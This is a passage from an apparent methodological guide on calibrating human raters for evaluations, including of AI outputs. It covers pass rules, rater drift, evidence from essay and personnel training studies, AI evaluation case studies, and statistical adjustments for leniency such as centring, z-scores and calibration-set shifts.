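Each ruling goes into the guidelines before the session ends, in words that someone who wasn't there could follow. A rule such as "an answer that cites a nonexistent source can score at most 2 for accuracy" helps raters score the next answer, while a note such as "we agreed on a 2 for answer 4" does not. Ariel and Laban turned the errors that emerged during calibration into a list of eight warnings for raters. For example, raters should not treat a long reply as a substantial one, or mark a reply down for being blunt.

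### Testing on fresh items

After the discussion, the raters score a new set of outputs alone to test whether they can apply the rulings, since they could score the old outputs correctly from memory. The organiser should decide beforehand what counts as passing. Otherwise, the organiser may be tempted to accept whatever result the group achieves, or to exclude raters whose scores are inconvenient.

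A pass rule might require each rater's average to be within 0.3 points of the average reference score. How well the rule works depends on the number of outputs. The table assumes that a rater's random error is typically 0.8 points, as in the earlier examples, and that the reference scores are exact.

| Fresh outputs | Chance that a rater with no leniency fails | Chance that a rater lenient by 0.5 passes |
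|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 28% |
| 20 | 9% | 13% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 2% |

Five outputs are enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding, but not to certify that a rater is neither lenient nor strict. With 20 outputs, the rule is wrong roughly one time in ten either way. Scores that are too high and too low can also cancel out in the average, so it is sensible to add a second condition, such as no more than two scores out of 20 that differ from the reference by two points or more.

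Each criterion needs its own agreement check in the calibration round. Bi and colleagues had their raters score five new explanations after training, and began the main evaluation when Krippendorff's alpha across all the criteria exceeded 0.60. In that evaluation, alpha averaged about 0.61 over the seven criteria, but it ranged from 0.84 for logical coherence to 0.32 for diagram layout and 0.30 for visual consistency between diagrams. The two diagram criteria were the ones that the training had emphasised, and the researchers conclude that their definitions need more work. Setting a minimum alpha for each criterion might have exposed the problem before the 20 raters made 4,200 judgments.

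The timing of the test matters as well. Ariel and Laban set a target of 0.70 for kappa, but they measured it on the finished scores. They met the target. If they had missed it, they would have found out only after scoring thousands of replies.

When a rater fails, the organiser should first check whether the rater is actually right. If not, the rater can review the relevant rulings, ask questions and try another fresh set. Bi and colleagues gave extra feedback to raters who agreed too little with the group, but they don't specify the threshold. A rater who still scores consistently higher or lower than the others can stay if the organiser measures the difference and adjusts for it later. A rater with erratic scores is a bigger problem, because no adjustment can remove random error, and may be better suited to other work. In a descriptive project, the organiser can exclude raters for careless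 answers but not for unusual opinions.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest instead flagging the most lenient 2.5 percent and the most severe 2.5 percent of raters. This is practical for a large pool, but it always flags someone in it, even if the raters barely differ. A limit in points is better for deciding who may start work.

### Checking again during the work

Raters can drift away from the guidelines after passing the test, especially if the work takes weeks. Kaliosis and colleagues had their two raters meet after every 50 interviews to discuss discrepancies, but didn't let them change earlier scores. In a study by He and colleagues, 15 raters trained on pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos. The researchers then checked 10 to 20 percent of the work as it came in, gave feedback to inconsistent raters and required them to revise their scores.

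Revising earlier scores makes the final data more consistent if a rater clearly misunderstood a rule. An organiser who revises them can save the original scores in a separate column, which preserves a record of how raters judged at the time and keeps drift visible.

To measure drift, the organiser can mix a few outputs with known scores into each batch without telling raters which they are. Repeating old outputs also works, as long as raters have had time to forget them. Limiting workload may help prevent drift from fatigue. Ariel and Laban allow at most 20 replies before a ten-minute break and 60 replies a day.

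Rules added during scoring can make the comparison between systems unfair. For example, the group might decide halfway through that an answer with an invented source can score at most 2 for accuracy. If raters have already finished system A but not system B, the rule will lower only B's scores, and A will look more accurate. The organiser can have raters rescore the earlier answers that cite sources, or save the new rule for the next project. The risk is much smaller if every batch contains all the systems' answers to the same questions, because the rule then takes effect for all the systems at once.

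## How far calibration sessions reduce leniency differences

Calibration sessions tend to make raters more consistent and bring their scores closer to the guidelines, but they are less reliable at making strict and lenient raters equally generous. Few studies have directly measured the effect on leniency, and some of those still found clear differences after the training.

### What would prove an effect

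Leniency differences can be measured by how far apart raters' averages are when everyone scores the same outputs. In the clearest test of a calibration session, researchers would measure this spread before the session and again afterwards, on outputs the raters had never seen, and do the same with similar raters who had no session. Suppose raters are randomly assigned to the two groups. If the standard deviation of leniency falls from 0.4 points to 0.2 in the trained group and stays at 0.4 in the untrained group, the session is the likely cause.

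Without an untrained comparison group, researchers can't separate the session's effect from the effects of other changes. Raters get used to a scale with practice. The second set of outputs may also be easier to score. If most of them deserve a 5, strict and lenient raters will give similar scores whether or not they attended a session.

Some study designs can make calibration sessions look more effective than they were. If raters rescore the outputs they discussed, the test partly measures their memory. If a project drops the raters who did badly, agreement rises even if nobody learned anything.

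Extreme raters also tend to move towards the average without a session. Suppose leniency has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a rater's random error on a single output is typically 0.8 points, and the organiser measures each rater on ten outputs. If a rater scores 1 point above the average, part of that difference is probably random error, and on the next ten outputs the rater will on average be only 0.7 points above it. An organiser who sends only the strictest and most lenient raters to a session could mistake this change for an effect of the session. Comparing the spread of the whole group before and after the session avoids this mistake, because random error pushes other raters to the extremes the second time.

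Higher agreement doesn't prove that leniency differences have shrunk. Raters may have become less erratic while staying just as strict or lenient. They may also agree closely without being accurate, as the two psychology students did in Kaliosis and colleagues' study.

Finally, a convincing test needs many raters. If seven untrained raters have a spread of 0.4, the spread among seven trained raters would have to be below about 0.17 for a standard test to rule out chance. With 50 raters in each group, a spread of 0.3 among the trained raters would be low enough. An organiser with a large pool can easily get an untrained group by holding the session for a random half of the raters, having everyone score the same new outputs, and then holding the session for the other half.

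### Essay raters

Language testers have mostly studied rater training with essays. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) followed 16 raters, eight experienced and eight new, through the training for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. The raters scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays before and after the training, on content, rhetorical control and language. Cushing Weigle used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate how severe and how consistent each rater was.

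Before training, the new raters tended to be stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards, the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making each rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give the same scores.

All 16 raters took the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The raters still differed in severity afterward, but the training may have reduced those differences. If a session halved the spread of leniency from 0.4 to 0.2, and each rater then scored 100 outputs with the same random error as before, each average would have a standard error of only 0.08, and a test would still easily detect the differences.

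Other studies disagree about how much training helps. *Teachers as raters* (Skar and Jølle, 2017) cites several that found only a marginal effect, including Lumley and McNamara (1995) and Elder and colleagues (2007). It also cites a 2004 study by Brown, Glasswell and Harland in which training appeared to increase reliability.

Knoch and colleagues (2007), in *Re-training writing raters online*, found almost the reverse of Cushing Weigle's pattern when they retrained raters for a university test that identifies students who need help with academic English. Online and face-to-face training both brought the raters closer together in severity, and online training may have worked slightly better. The raters were already consistent, so their consistency had less room to improve. The study had no group that went without retraining, so it can't show how much the raters would have converged anyway.

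A single session may be too short to change how people use a rating scale. Norway tried longer training after abandoning a national writing test in 2006 because its raters were unreliable. In 2010 the Norwegian Writing Centre set up a panel that grew to about 80 teachers, expecting them to slowly develop a shared standard. The teachers attended seven workshops of two or three days in the first two years and two workshops a year after that. Each workshop had lectures on the scales and on sample texts, after which the teachers scored dozens of texts in changing pairs so that no pair would develop its own habits.

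In autumn 2010, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.46. Five years later, Skar and Jølle had eight randomly chosen members of the panel score the same 50 texts on six scales. The teachers' scores varied widely, and so did their descriptions in interviews of how they judged texts. The workshops may still have helped, since three of the eight had been on the panel for only two years and no untrained teachers scored the texts for comparison. But the teachers were not interchangeable, and the centre corrected students' results for the severity of their raters rather than relying on the workshops to remove the differences.

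### Training people to rate performance

Personnel researchers have more often compared trained raters with an untrained group. An early approach, error training, warned raters about errors such as halo and leniency. But a rater who learns that leniency is an error can lower every score without learning what a 3 should mean.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, then had them rate people on video. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Accuracy training reduced leniency and made ratings more accurate. But leniency can fall in an experiment like this because the whole group becomes less generous, even if the raters still differ from each other as much as before.

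In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, an experiment with 123 students, training likewise reduced halo without improving accuracy. Ratings that look free of rater errors may therefore be no more accurate than others. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and measures of halo, leniency and restricted range.

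Most researchers now prefer frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard. In a typical 45-minute session, the trainer reads out the definitions and anchors and describes behaviour that fits each level. Everyone then watches and rates a practice video. The trainer writes the ratings on a whiteboard, the group discusses them, and the trainer gives the correct score and explains it. This is close to a calibration round, except that the trainer already knows the correct score.

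*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the research on four kinds of training, including error training and frame-of-reference training, and examined their effects on halo, leniency and two kinds of accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

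The size of the benefit depends on how researchers define accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and expert scores. Constant leniency doesn't affect a correlation, so a rater could improve greatly on this measure and still score a full point too high.

*Beyond rating accuracy*, a later analysis by Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), comes closer to measuring leniency differences themselves. It combined four studies in which 471 students rated two videos of an executive meeting a subordinate. Experts had judged one performance poor and the other good. The researchers randomly assigned the students to frame-of-reference training or to a session in which the trainer read out the definitions and showed a general film about assessing performance. The trained students practised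 on a different video, so both test videos were new to them.

The table converts the published variances into standard deviations, in points on the study's scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of differences between scores | Trained | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards both videos | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Leniency towards one video in particular | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Everything else, including random error | 0.54 | 0.69 |

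Training didn't reduce constant leniency, which was small in both groups, but it did reduce differences in how generous raters were to a particular performance. Combining the two kinds of leniency gives a spread of 0.41 points on any one video for trained raters and 0.52 for the comparison group. Both this spread and random error were about a fifth smaller for trained raters.

With only two videos, it is hard to separate constant leniency from a reaction to one particular executive, so the combined figures are safer to rely on than the separate rows. Most of the students had never rated anyone's work before, and the researchers had chosen videos in which the important behaviour was easy to see, so experienced raters of long, technical answers might improve less.

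Training also helped the students to tell the two performances apart. Trained students gave the poor performance an average overall score of 2.67 and the good one 3.86, compared with 2.94 and 3.93 in the comparison group. Gorman and colleagues conclude that training mainly helps people to recognise poor performance, because the averages for the good performance barely differed. But trained raters also agreed more about the good performance. The standard deviation of their overall scores for it was about 25% lower than without training (0.47 compared with 0.63), while for the poor performance it was about 15% lower (0.61 compared with 0.72). This is encouraging for evaluations of strong language models, where most outputs are good.

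Practice with feedback seems to be the most useful part of such training. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback strengthened the effect. The training content made raters agree more but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. An organiser with only an hour may therefore do better to have raters score examples and see the reference scores than to spend most of the time explaining the scale.

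The benefit may last long enough for a short project. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) describes an experiment that tested raters immediately after frame-of-reference training and again after two weeks in which they didn't use it. The trained raters' scores were closer to experts' scores than a control group's were. Many evaluations last much longer than two weeks, so the result doesn't rule out later drift.

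### Evaluations of AI output

Some recent AI evaluations describe their calibration sessions in enough detail to assess them. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots that offer mental-health support encourage users to depend on them. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology and related programmes scored replies from five language models on attributes such as directness and empathy, attended a workshop to resolve disagreements, and then scored a second set of conversations. The researchers compared both rounds with scores that three experts had agreed on.

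| Reviewer | Agreement with experts before | Agreement after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The second round used new material, so the reviewers couldn't improve just by remembering the discussion. Badawi and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6 points, but that figure leaves out reviewer 7, whom they removed from the panel after the second round. With all seven reviewers, the average gain is 3.8 points.

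Even the smaller figure may overstate the effect of the workshop. The study had no untrained group, so practice or easier conversations could explain some of the gain. Each reviewer gave about 400 scores per round, but the published percentages imply that these scores covered replies to just five client messages. If the five messages in the second round were a little clearer, all the reviewers would have improved. Reviewers 3, 5 and 6 started with some of the lowest agreement and gained the most, a pattern that chance alone would also tend to produce.

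The published figures are also inconsistent. Second-round agreement for the six remaining reviewers is 78.8 percent in the main results, but about 77 percent when calculated from the breakdown by attribute type. With the lower figure, their average gain would be just under 3 points, and reviewers 1 and 4 would have got slightly worse.

These results provide little evidence about leniency. After the workshop, the six reviewers' scores differed from the experts' by between −0.12 and +0.11 points on average, but Badawi and colleagues report no comparable figures from before it. The averages also combine desirable attributes, such as accurate empathy, with warnings, such as harmful validation, for which a high score is bad. A lenient reviewer would score the desirable attributes too high and the warnings too low, and the two errors could cancel out.

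The Salesforce study *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences between raters more clearly, although its raters listened to audio instead of reading text. Three contractors scored recordings of conversations between a customer-service AI and a caller on eight criteria, each from 1 to 5. Before the main work, each contractor scored the same five recordings alone. They then met with a moderator, went through their disagreements one criterion at a time and agreed how to interpret ambiguous rules. They didn't change the anchors, and they recorded their decisions only informally.

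Each contractor then scored the same 209 recordings. On speech clarity, one averaged 3.74 and another 4.85, a gap of 1.11 points. On audio clarity, the averages ranged from 3.66 to 4.78, a gap of 1.12. Differences in the material therefore can't explain these gaps, and 209 recordings are enough to rule out chance.

Sayyad and colleagues don't report the gaps between raters before the meeting, so the meeting may have narrowed them. It was also a weak way to detect them. If a rater's random error is typically 0.8 points, the difference between two raters' averages over five recordings has a standard error of about 0.5, so even a gap of 1.1 points could look like chance. More practice recordings would have made the gaps easier to detect.

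The study's agreement statistics could also obscure the difference in leniency. For speech clarity, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.15. Sayyad and colleagues attribute such low values to scores bunched near the top of the scale. Bunching probably contributed, but so did the large difference in leniency. All three human raters were within one point of each other on only 51 percent of the recordings. The paper cites 91 percent agreement within one point as a sign that the human panel mostly agreed, but that figure compares an AI judge with the average of the three raters.

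*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement, but its design can't show whether calibration worked. Two coders scored 180 conversations with language models from 0 to 2 on three qualities, including how well a reply helped the user check the answer. The coders then discussed borderline cases on a call and tightened the definitions. For example, one coder had given a 1 and the other a 2 to a warning that medication interactions depend on kidney function. They agreed that a 2 requires the model to name something it can't verify and explain why that matters.

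Both coders then scored the same 180 conversations again. Where kappa could be calculated, it ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 for the three models. Vishwarupe and colleagues report agreement only for this second round, so it can't be compared with the first. Rescoring everything was sensible because it applied the clearer definitions to all the data. But the coders had already read every conversation and discussed some of them, so their agreement might be lower on new ones.

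### Why leniency often survives

Discussion is better suited to correcting a misread rule than a general habit of scoring strictly or leniently. A rater who learns the right rule can apply it to every later output. But if a rater just expects more from an output before giving it a 4, the group may settle the scores of the five or ten outputs it discusses without changing what that rater expects. Skar and Jølle cite research that supports this explanation, which found that teachers often paid too little attention to the shared framework and relied more on their own unspoken ways of judging.

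Essay research and personnel research give different impressions of training partly because their studies test different things. Cushing Weigle tested whether raters still differed after training, while Gorman and colleagues compared trained people with a group that had no such training. A session that reduces the spread of leniency by a fifth could produce a detectable improvement over the comparison group and still leave highly significant differences among the raters.

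The raters also differed in experience. Many of the personnel experiments used students, who had rated little before and had few habits to change, while the eight Norwegian teachers had taught for an average of 20 years. The teachers also scored their texts wherever they liked over two weeks, whereas the students in Gorman and colleagues' analysis rated the videos immediately after the training.

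Feedback may matter as well. In frame-of-reference training, trainers tell raters the correct score. The Norwegian teachers saw sample texts for each level, but they spent much of their practice discussing texts with a partner, and part of each workshop was unsupervised. Two strict teachers in a pair could easily have confirmed each other's standards.

Nobody knows yet which of these differences matters most. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, notes that researchers have studied rater training far less for large writing tests than in personnel psychology. Evaluations of language models share features with both fields. Crowd workers may resemble the inexperienced students, while doctors and lawyers who score specialist answers may have habits as settled as the teachers'.

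Even a modest reduction in leniency differences is useful. If a session reduced the spread from 0.4 points to 0.32, as the personnel results suggest it might, the average leniency of three raters would typically differ from the pool's by 0.18 points instead of 0.23. An organiser would need about five raters to match this without a session. The session may also reduce random error and correct misunderstandings, which adding raters does less efficiently.

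But a system's average score from those three raters would still be uncertain by about 0.36 points either way, which can easily decide whether the system passes. An organiser who plans to adjust for the remaining leniency should measure it after the session, because the session may have made raters stricter or more lenient than their earlier scores suggest.

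## Adjusting scores with rater averages and a shared calibration set

Organisers can adjust scores after the rating is finished, and the simplest adjustments need only a spreadsheet. Centring means subtracting a rater's own average from each of that rater's scores. Adding the whole panel's average back keeps the results on the original scale:

centred score = score − rater's average + panel's average

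A z-score also divides by the rater's standard deviation, so that raters who bunch their scores and raters who spread them out end up with the same spread:

z-score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

A calibration-set shift uses only outputs that every rater scored:

shifted score = score − (rater's average on the set − reference average on the set)

Centring and z-scores treat every difference between raters' averages as a difference in leniency. If the raters saw different systems, this can remove real differences in quality. Suppose one rater scores four outputs from system A and another scores four from system B. Both score accurately, and A is two points better. On the calibration set, both raters average 3.0, which matches the reference.

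| Scores | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2 |
| Centred | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 0 |
| z-scores | −1, 1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 |
| Shifted by calibration set | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2 |

Centring does no harm in a crossed design, but comparing systems doesn't require it because constant leniency already cancels. Centring is most useful when the assignment is slightly unbalanced. In the earlier example, one rater is lenient by 0.4 and the other is strict by 0.4, and the two systems' outputs truly average 3.6 (A) and 3.8 (B).

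| Lenient rater's share of A and of B | Original scores | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | B ahead by 0.20 | B ahead by 0.20 |
| 60% and 40% | B ahead by 0.04 | B ahead by 0.19 |
| 90% and 10% | A ahead by 0.44 | B ahead by 0.07 |
| 100% and 0% | A ahead by 0.60 | Tie |

Centring removes the leniency in every row. As the imbalance grows, it also removes more of the real gap between the systems, because each rater's average increasingly reflects one system's quality.

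Z-scores can correct centrality, which centring can't. A cautious rater's 2, 3 and 4 become the same z-scores as the correct 1, 3 and 5. But a rater's spread also depends on which outputs they rate. If one rater receives only outputs that deserve a 4 or a 5, in equal numbers, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a one-point difference becomes a difference of 2 in z-scores. For a rater whose outputs are spread evenly from 1 to 5, it becomes about 0.7. The organiser also can't compare z-scores with a pass mark without converting them back to the original scale.

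### Calibrating raters of different languages

Licht and colleagues introduced the calibration-set shift to machine translation so they could compare translation quality across 14 languages, both into and out of English. People who can rate Hindi translations usually can't rate Georgian ones, so each language had its own raters, and centring would have given all the languages the same average. But all the raters could read English, so the calibration set contained 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and a human translation of the same text.

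Raters scored these pairs on the XSTS scale, in addition to translations of 1,012 sentences in each direction. Their example is the rater who averages 3.2 instead of 3.0 and so loses 0.2 from every score, but in the study itself they adjusted whole languages rather than individual raters. They took the median of the raters' scores for each sentence pair and averaged these medians over the calibration set. The shift for each language was

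shift = consensus average − average of the medians

and they added it to that language's scores. Some of the changes were large.

| Language translated into English | Original average | Shift | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | −0.30 | 4.64 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | −0.41 | 4.47 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | +0.04 | 4.65 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | +0.49 | 4.19 |

Hindi fell from first place to third, just behind Portuguese. Licht and colleagues consider this order more plausible because the translation system was trained on 57 million Portuguese sentence pairs and fewer than 9 million Hindi ones. If a system needed an average of 4.0 to go into use, the Bulgarian one would pass only with its adjusted scores.

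To test the method, the researchers compared the human scores with spmBLEU, an automatic metric that counts word fragments a translation shares with a human translation. After the adjustment, the correlation rose from 0.797 to 0.854 overall, from 0.897 to 0.946 for translations into English, and from 0.711 to 0.772 for translations out of English.

It is awkward to judge human scores against an automatic metric, because researchers collect human scores partly to check such metrics. Licht and colleagues themselves call BLEU scores "notoriously meaningless". The scores depend on how literal the human reference translation is, and they tend to be lower for languages with complicated word forms, which makes comparisons between translations out of English especially doubtful. Translations into English are easier to compare because they all share the same English reference texts. But among these,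 Georgian averaged only 1.04 and accounts for nearly half the variance in the original human scores, so the correlation depends heavily on one language.

Correlation also can't show whether the adjusted scores are at the right level, because adding half a point to every language's scores wouldn't change the correlation. The result therefore gives some support to comparisons between languages, but it doesn't establish that a system with an adjusted score of 4.0 deserves to pass. The consensus scores came from earlier raters, who may all have been lenient.

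### Does leniency carry over to another task?

Licht and colleagues acknowledge a fair objection to their method, which assumes that raters apply the same standards to the calibration set and the main task. On the calibration set, raters compared two English sentences, but in the main task they compared an English sentence with a foreign one. A rater could be strict about small differences between English sentences and more forgiving when one sentence is in another language.

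Their results allow a partial check, because they also tried an adjustment based on the main task. Raters had scored human translations along with the machine's, so Licht and colleagues shifted each language's scores so that its human translations averaged 4.687, the average across all languages. For translations into English, the published averages imply that these shifts correlate at about 0.84 with those from the calibration set and typically differ from them by 0.14 points. By both methods, the Hindi raters were 0.30 too lenient and the Bulgarian raters 0.49 too strict. The methods gave opposite results for the Urdu raters, who were 0.10 too lenient by the calibration set and 0.18 too strict by the human translations.

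This suggests that much of the leniency carried over, although the check assumes that the human translations were equally good in every language. An evaluation in a single language can avoid the problem by using the same task and criteria for the calibration set as for the real work.

Licht and colleagues also combined the two methods by fitting a straight line, adjusted score = β × score + α. They chose β and α so that the calibration set and the human translations each had its fixed average. The correlation with the automatic metric was 0.839, slightly lower than with the simple shift.

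Licht and colleagues used sentence pairs on which several earlier raters had agreed, which gives reliable reference scores but may have made the shifts too small. Raters with different cut-points disagree mostly about borderline cases, so a set with few such cases probably understates how much their leniency differs.

### What WMT's raters did with a 100-point scale

Knowles and Lo examined how raters differ when they score the same translations in the same order. They used WMT's common set from 2022, which raters scored on a slider from 0 to 100. The table gives the rank correlations between pairs of raters, which measure how similarly two raters rank the translations, regardless of the scores they give.

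| Translation | Raters | Shared segments | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 16 | 93 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| English to German | 14 | 93 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| English to Croatian | 13 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| English to Japanese | 17 | 95 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| English to Chinese | 8 | 100 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Chinese to English | 12 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

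One English-to-Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Knowles and Lo describe this as the kind of problem z-scores should solve, provided the rater ranks the translations as others do. But this rater belonged to several of the least correlated pairs, including one with a rank correlation of −0.10. Z-scores would have given this rater's scores the same spread as everyone else's without improving the rater's agreement with others about which translations were good.

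Another rater used only five values, from 83 to 87, for 100 translations. The counts that Knowles and Lo report imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a one-point difference on the slider becomes a difference of 1.3 after conversion to z-scores. For a rater with a standard deviation of 20, the same z-score difference would require 26 points. According to earlier research, one point on these sliders can span as few as six pixels, so a slight mouse movement could look like a major difference in quality.

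A third rater gave 53 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34, all close to marks on the slider. In earlier years, when the marks were in different places, raters who clustered their scores did so around those marks. Such raters are in effect using a short Likert scale, while others use dozens of different values. Knowles and Lo suggest telling raters whether to use the whole slider.

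WMT sometimes calculated z-scores separately for each batch of 100 to 200 segments, which could change the order of a rater's own scores. Suppose a rater averages 80 on a batch of strong translations and 60 on a batch of weak ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. An 85 in the strong batch becomes a z-score of 0.5 and a 75 in the weak batch becomes 1.5, so the translation the rater liked less now has the higher score. In the real data, the rank correlation between a rater's original scores and the batch z-scores, which would be 1 if the order had stayed the same, was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76.

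Knowles and Lo recommend calculating the average and standard deviation from the calibration set instead:

adjusted z-score = (score − rater's average on the set) / rater's standard deviation on the set

This adjustment keeps each rater's scores in their original order. Because everyone scored the same translations, the translations can't explain why raters differ in average and spread. The median and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) would also work, and a few extreme scores affect them less.

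Raters appeared, on visual inspection, to use the scale in much the same way on the calibration set as in the rest of their work, which supports using the set to adjust their other scores. Knowles and Lo also suggest that scoring the set first could give raters a shared sense of the quality to expect, but they had no data to test this.

Every rater should see the calibration set in the same order and with the same surrounding text, because nearby sentences can affect scores. WMT deliberately damaged some sentences to check that raters were paying attention. When raters scored an intact sentence again after a damaged one, they gave it 1.9 points less on average than they had in the original document. Scores for intact sentences that came before any damage barely changed.

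### What shifting and rescaling can't repair

Adding a constant to a rater's scores, or dividing them by a positive number, doesn't change their order, so the median rank correlation for English to Chinese would still be 0.14. Some of this disagreement may arise because the translations were similar in quality and therefore hard to rank. Adjusting for leniency doesn't average out random error or make people judge the same things. More raters can help with the first problem, and clearer guidelines can help with the second.

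Organisers could instead use the calibration set to select raters who agree with one another. Knowles and Lo warn that this may exclude people with valid reasons to disagree, such as speakers of a different dialect.

Shifting scores also can't recover distinctions that a rater never made. If a lenient rater gives a 5 to both a good answer and an excellent one, subtracting 0.5 turns both into 4.5. The adjustment can even overcorrect near the top of the scale. Suppose the calibration set contains only middling outputs, and a rater scores them one point too high. A strong system's outputs deserve equal numbers of 4s and 5s, but this rater gives them all a 5. Subtracting one point produces an average of 4.0 instead of the correct 4.5. The calibration set therefore needs some outputs as good as those of the systems under evaluation.

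A rater can also be lenient at one end of the scale and strict at the other. Sunkavalli found signs of this in language models that marked student essays from 0 to 1000. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. These figures exaggerate the pattern, since some essays were in the bottom fifth only because a human had scored them too low. A check on English essays with two independent human scores found the pattern clearly in two sets of essays, but not in a third, and the reverse in a fourth. Adding a constant to a rater's scores doesn't remove the pattern, but dividing by their standard deviation can if the scores are compressed evenly across the scale.

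Adjusting for a rater's overall leniency cannot remove their harshness towards one system. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from translations into Serbian, which has two alphabets. The systems were supposed to use Cyrillic, but some used Latin letters. Raters sometimes marked every word of these translations as an error, with scores from 10 to 90. On closer inspection, two of the systems seemed better than their scores suggested. A rater with average leniency on the calibration set could still have penalised them.

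### What WMT did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, WMT again gave raters a common task, which each completed once. Kocmi and colleagues say this lets them model each rater's bias and reliability, but their official scores are simple averages of the ratings, and they describe no adjustment for leniency. Each task mixed translations from several systems, which makes it harder for one rater's leniency to favour any one system.

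The correlation between raters on the common task ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.23 for English to Chinese, which had 39 raters. For two other language pairs, a single person did all the rating. If that person's leniency is constant, it can't favour a system, but it affects every score, so Kocmi and colleagues caution against comparing absolute scores between languages.

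WMT (2026) announced that raters would see several translations side by side that year. The conference apparently did this, since *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models, cites the results paper as "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested showing raters several translations at once, using translations into Japanese by nine machine systems and a human. Professional translators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100, in steps of five and with written anchors. When they saw three translations at once instead of one, the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17, and the time per segment fell by 31 percent.

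The final ranking used simple averages. Each rater in the experiment saw all the versions of a document, spread over several screens, so a rater's constant leniency cancelled out when systems were compared, as in any crossed design. The side-by-side display doesn't guarantee this, so if a larger evaluation showed raters only some of the systems, the organisers would still need to balance the assignment or adjust the scores.

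The display also seems to affect how generously people score. Across the ten sources of translations, scores averaged 73 when raters saw one translation at a time and 80 when they saw two. An organiser should therefore present the calibration set in the same way as the real work, or the shift may partly reflect the display.

### How many outputs the set needs

In Sunkavalli's results for the 12 model judges, a very small calibration set seems to be enough. For each judge, Sunkavalli calculated the average difference from human scores on a sample of essays and subtracted this average from the judge's scores on 400 other essays. The errors below are root-mean-square errors averaged over the judges.

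| Essays used to calculate the shift | Error on other essays, out of 1000 points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays achieve most of the improvement. But the table measures errors on single essays, and these remain large even after a perfect shift. If a judge typically misses by 160 points for reasons other than leniency, a shift calculated from n essays has an error of 160/√n. The combined error on another essay is then

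160 × √(1 + 1/n)

or 168, 163 and 161 points for 10, 30 and 100 essays, almost exactly what Sunkavalli found. With ten essays, the error in the shift itself is about 51 points, but it barely shows beside the much larger error on each essay.

Language model evaluations usually report averages over many outputs. Averaging largely cancels errors on single outputs, but an error in a rater's shift affects every output that rater scored. Averages therefore benefit a good deal when the shift's error falls from 51 points with ten essays to 16 with a hundred.

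The same reasoning applies to people who score from 1 to 5. In the earlier examples, leniency typically puts a rater's unadjusted scores off by 0.4 points, and random error is 0.8 points. Assuming these values and exact reference scores, the table shows how much of the error from leniency remains after a shift.

| Outputs in the set | Error left after the full shift | Error left after a partial shift |
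|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With only four outputs, the full shift introduces as much error as it removes. A partial shift is safer because it allows for the chance that some of the measured leniency is luck. The organiser multiplies the measured leniency by

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.8²/n)

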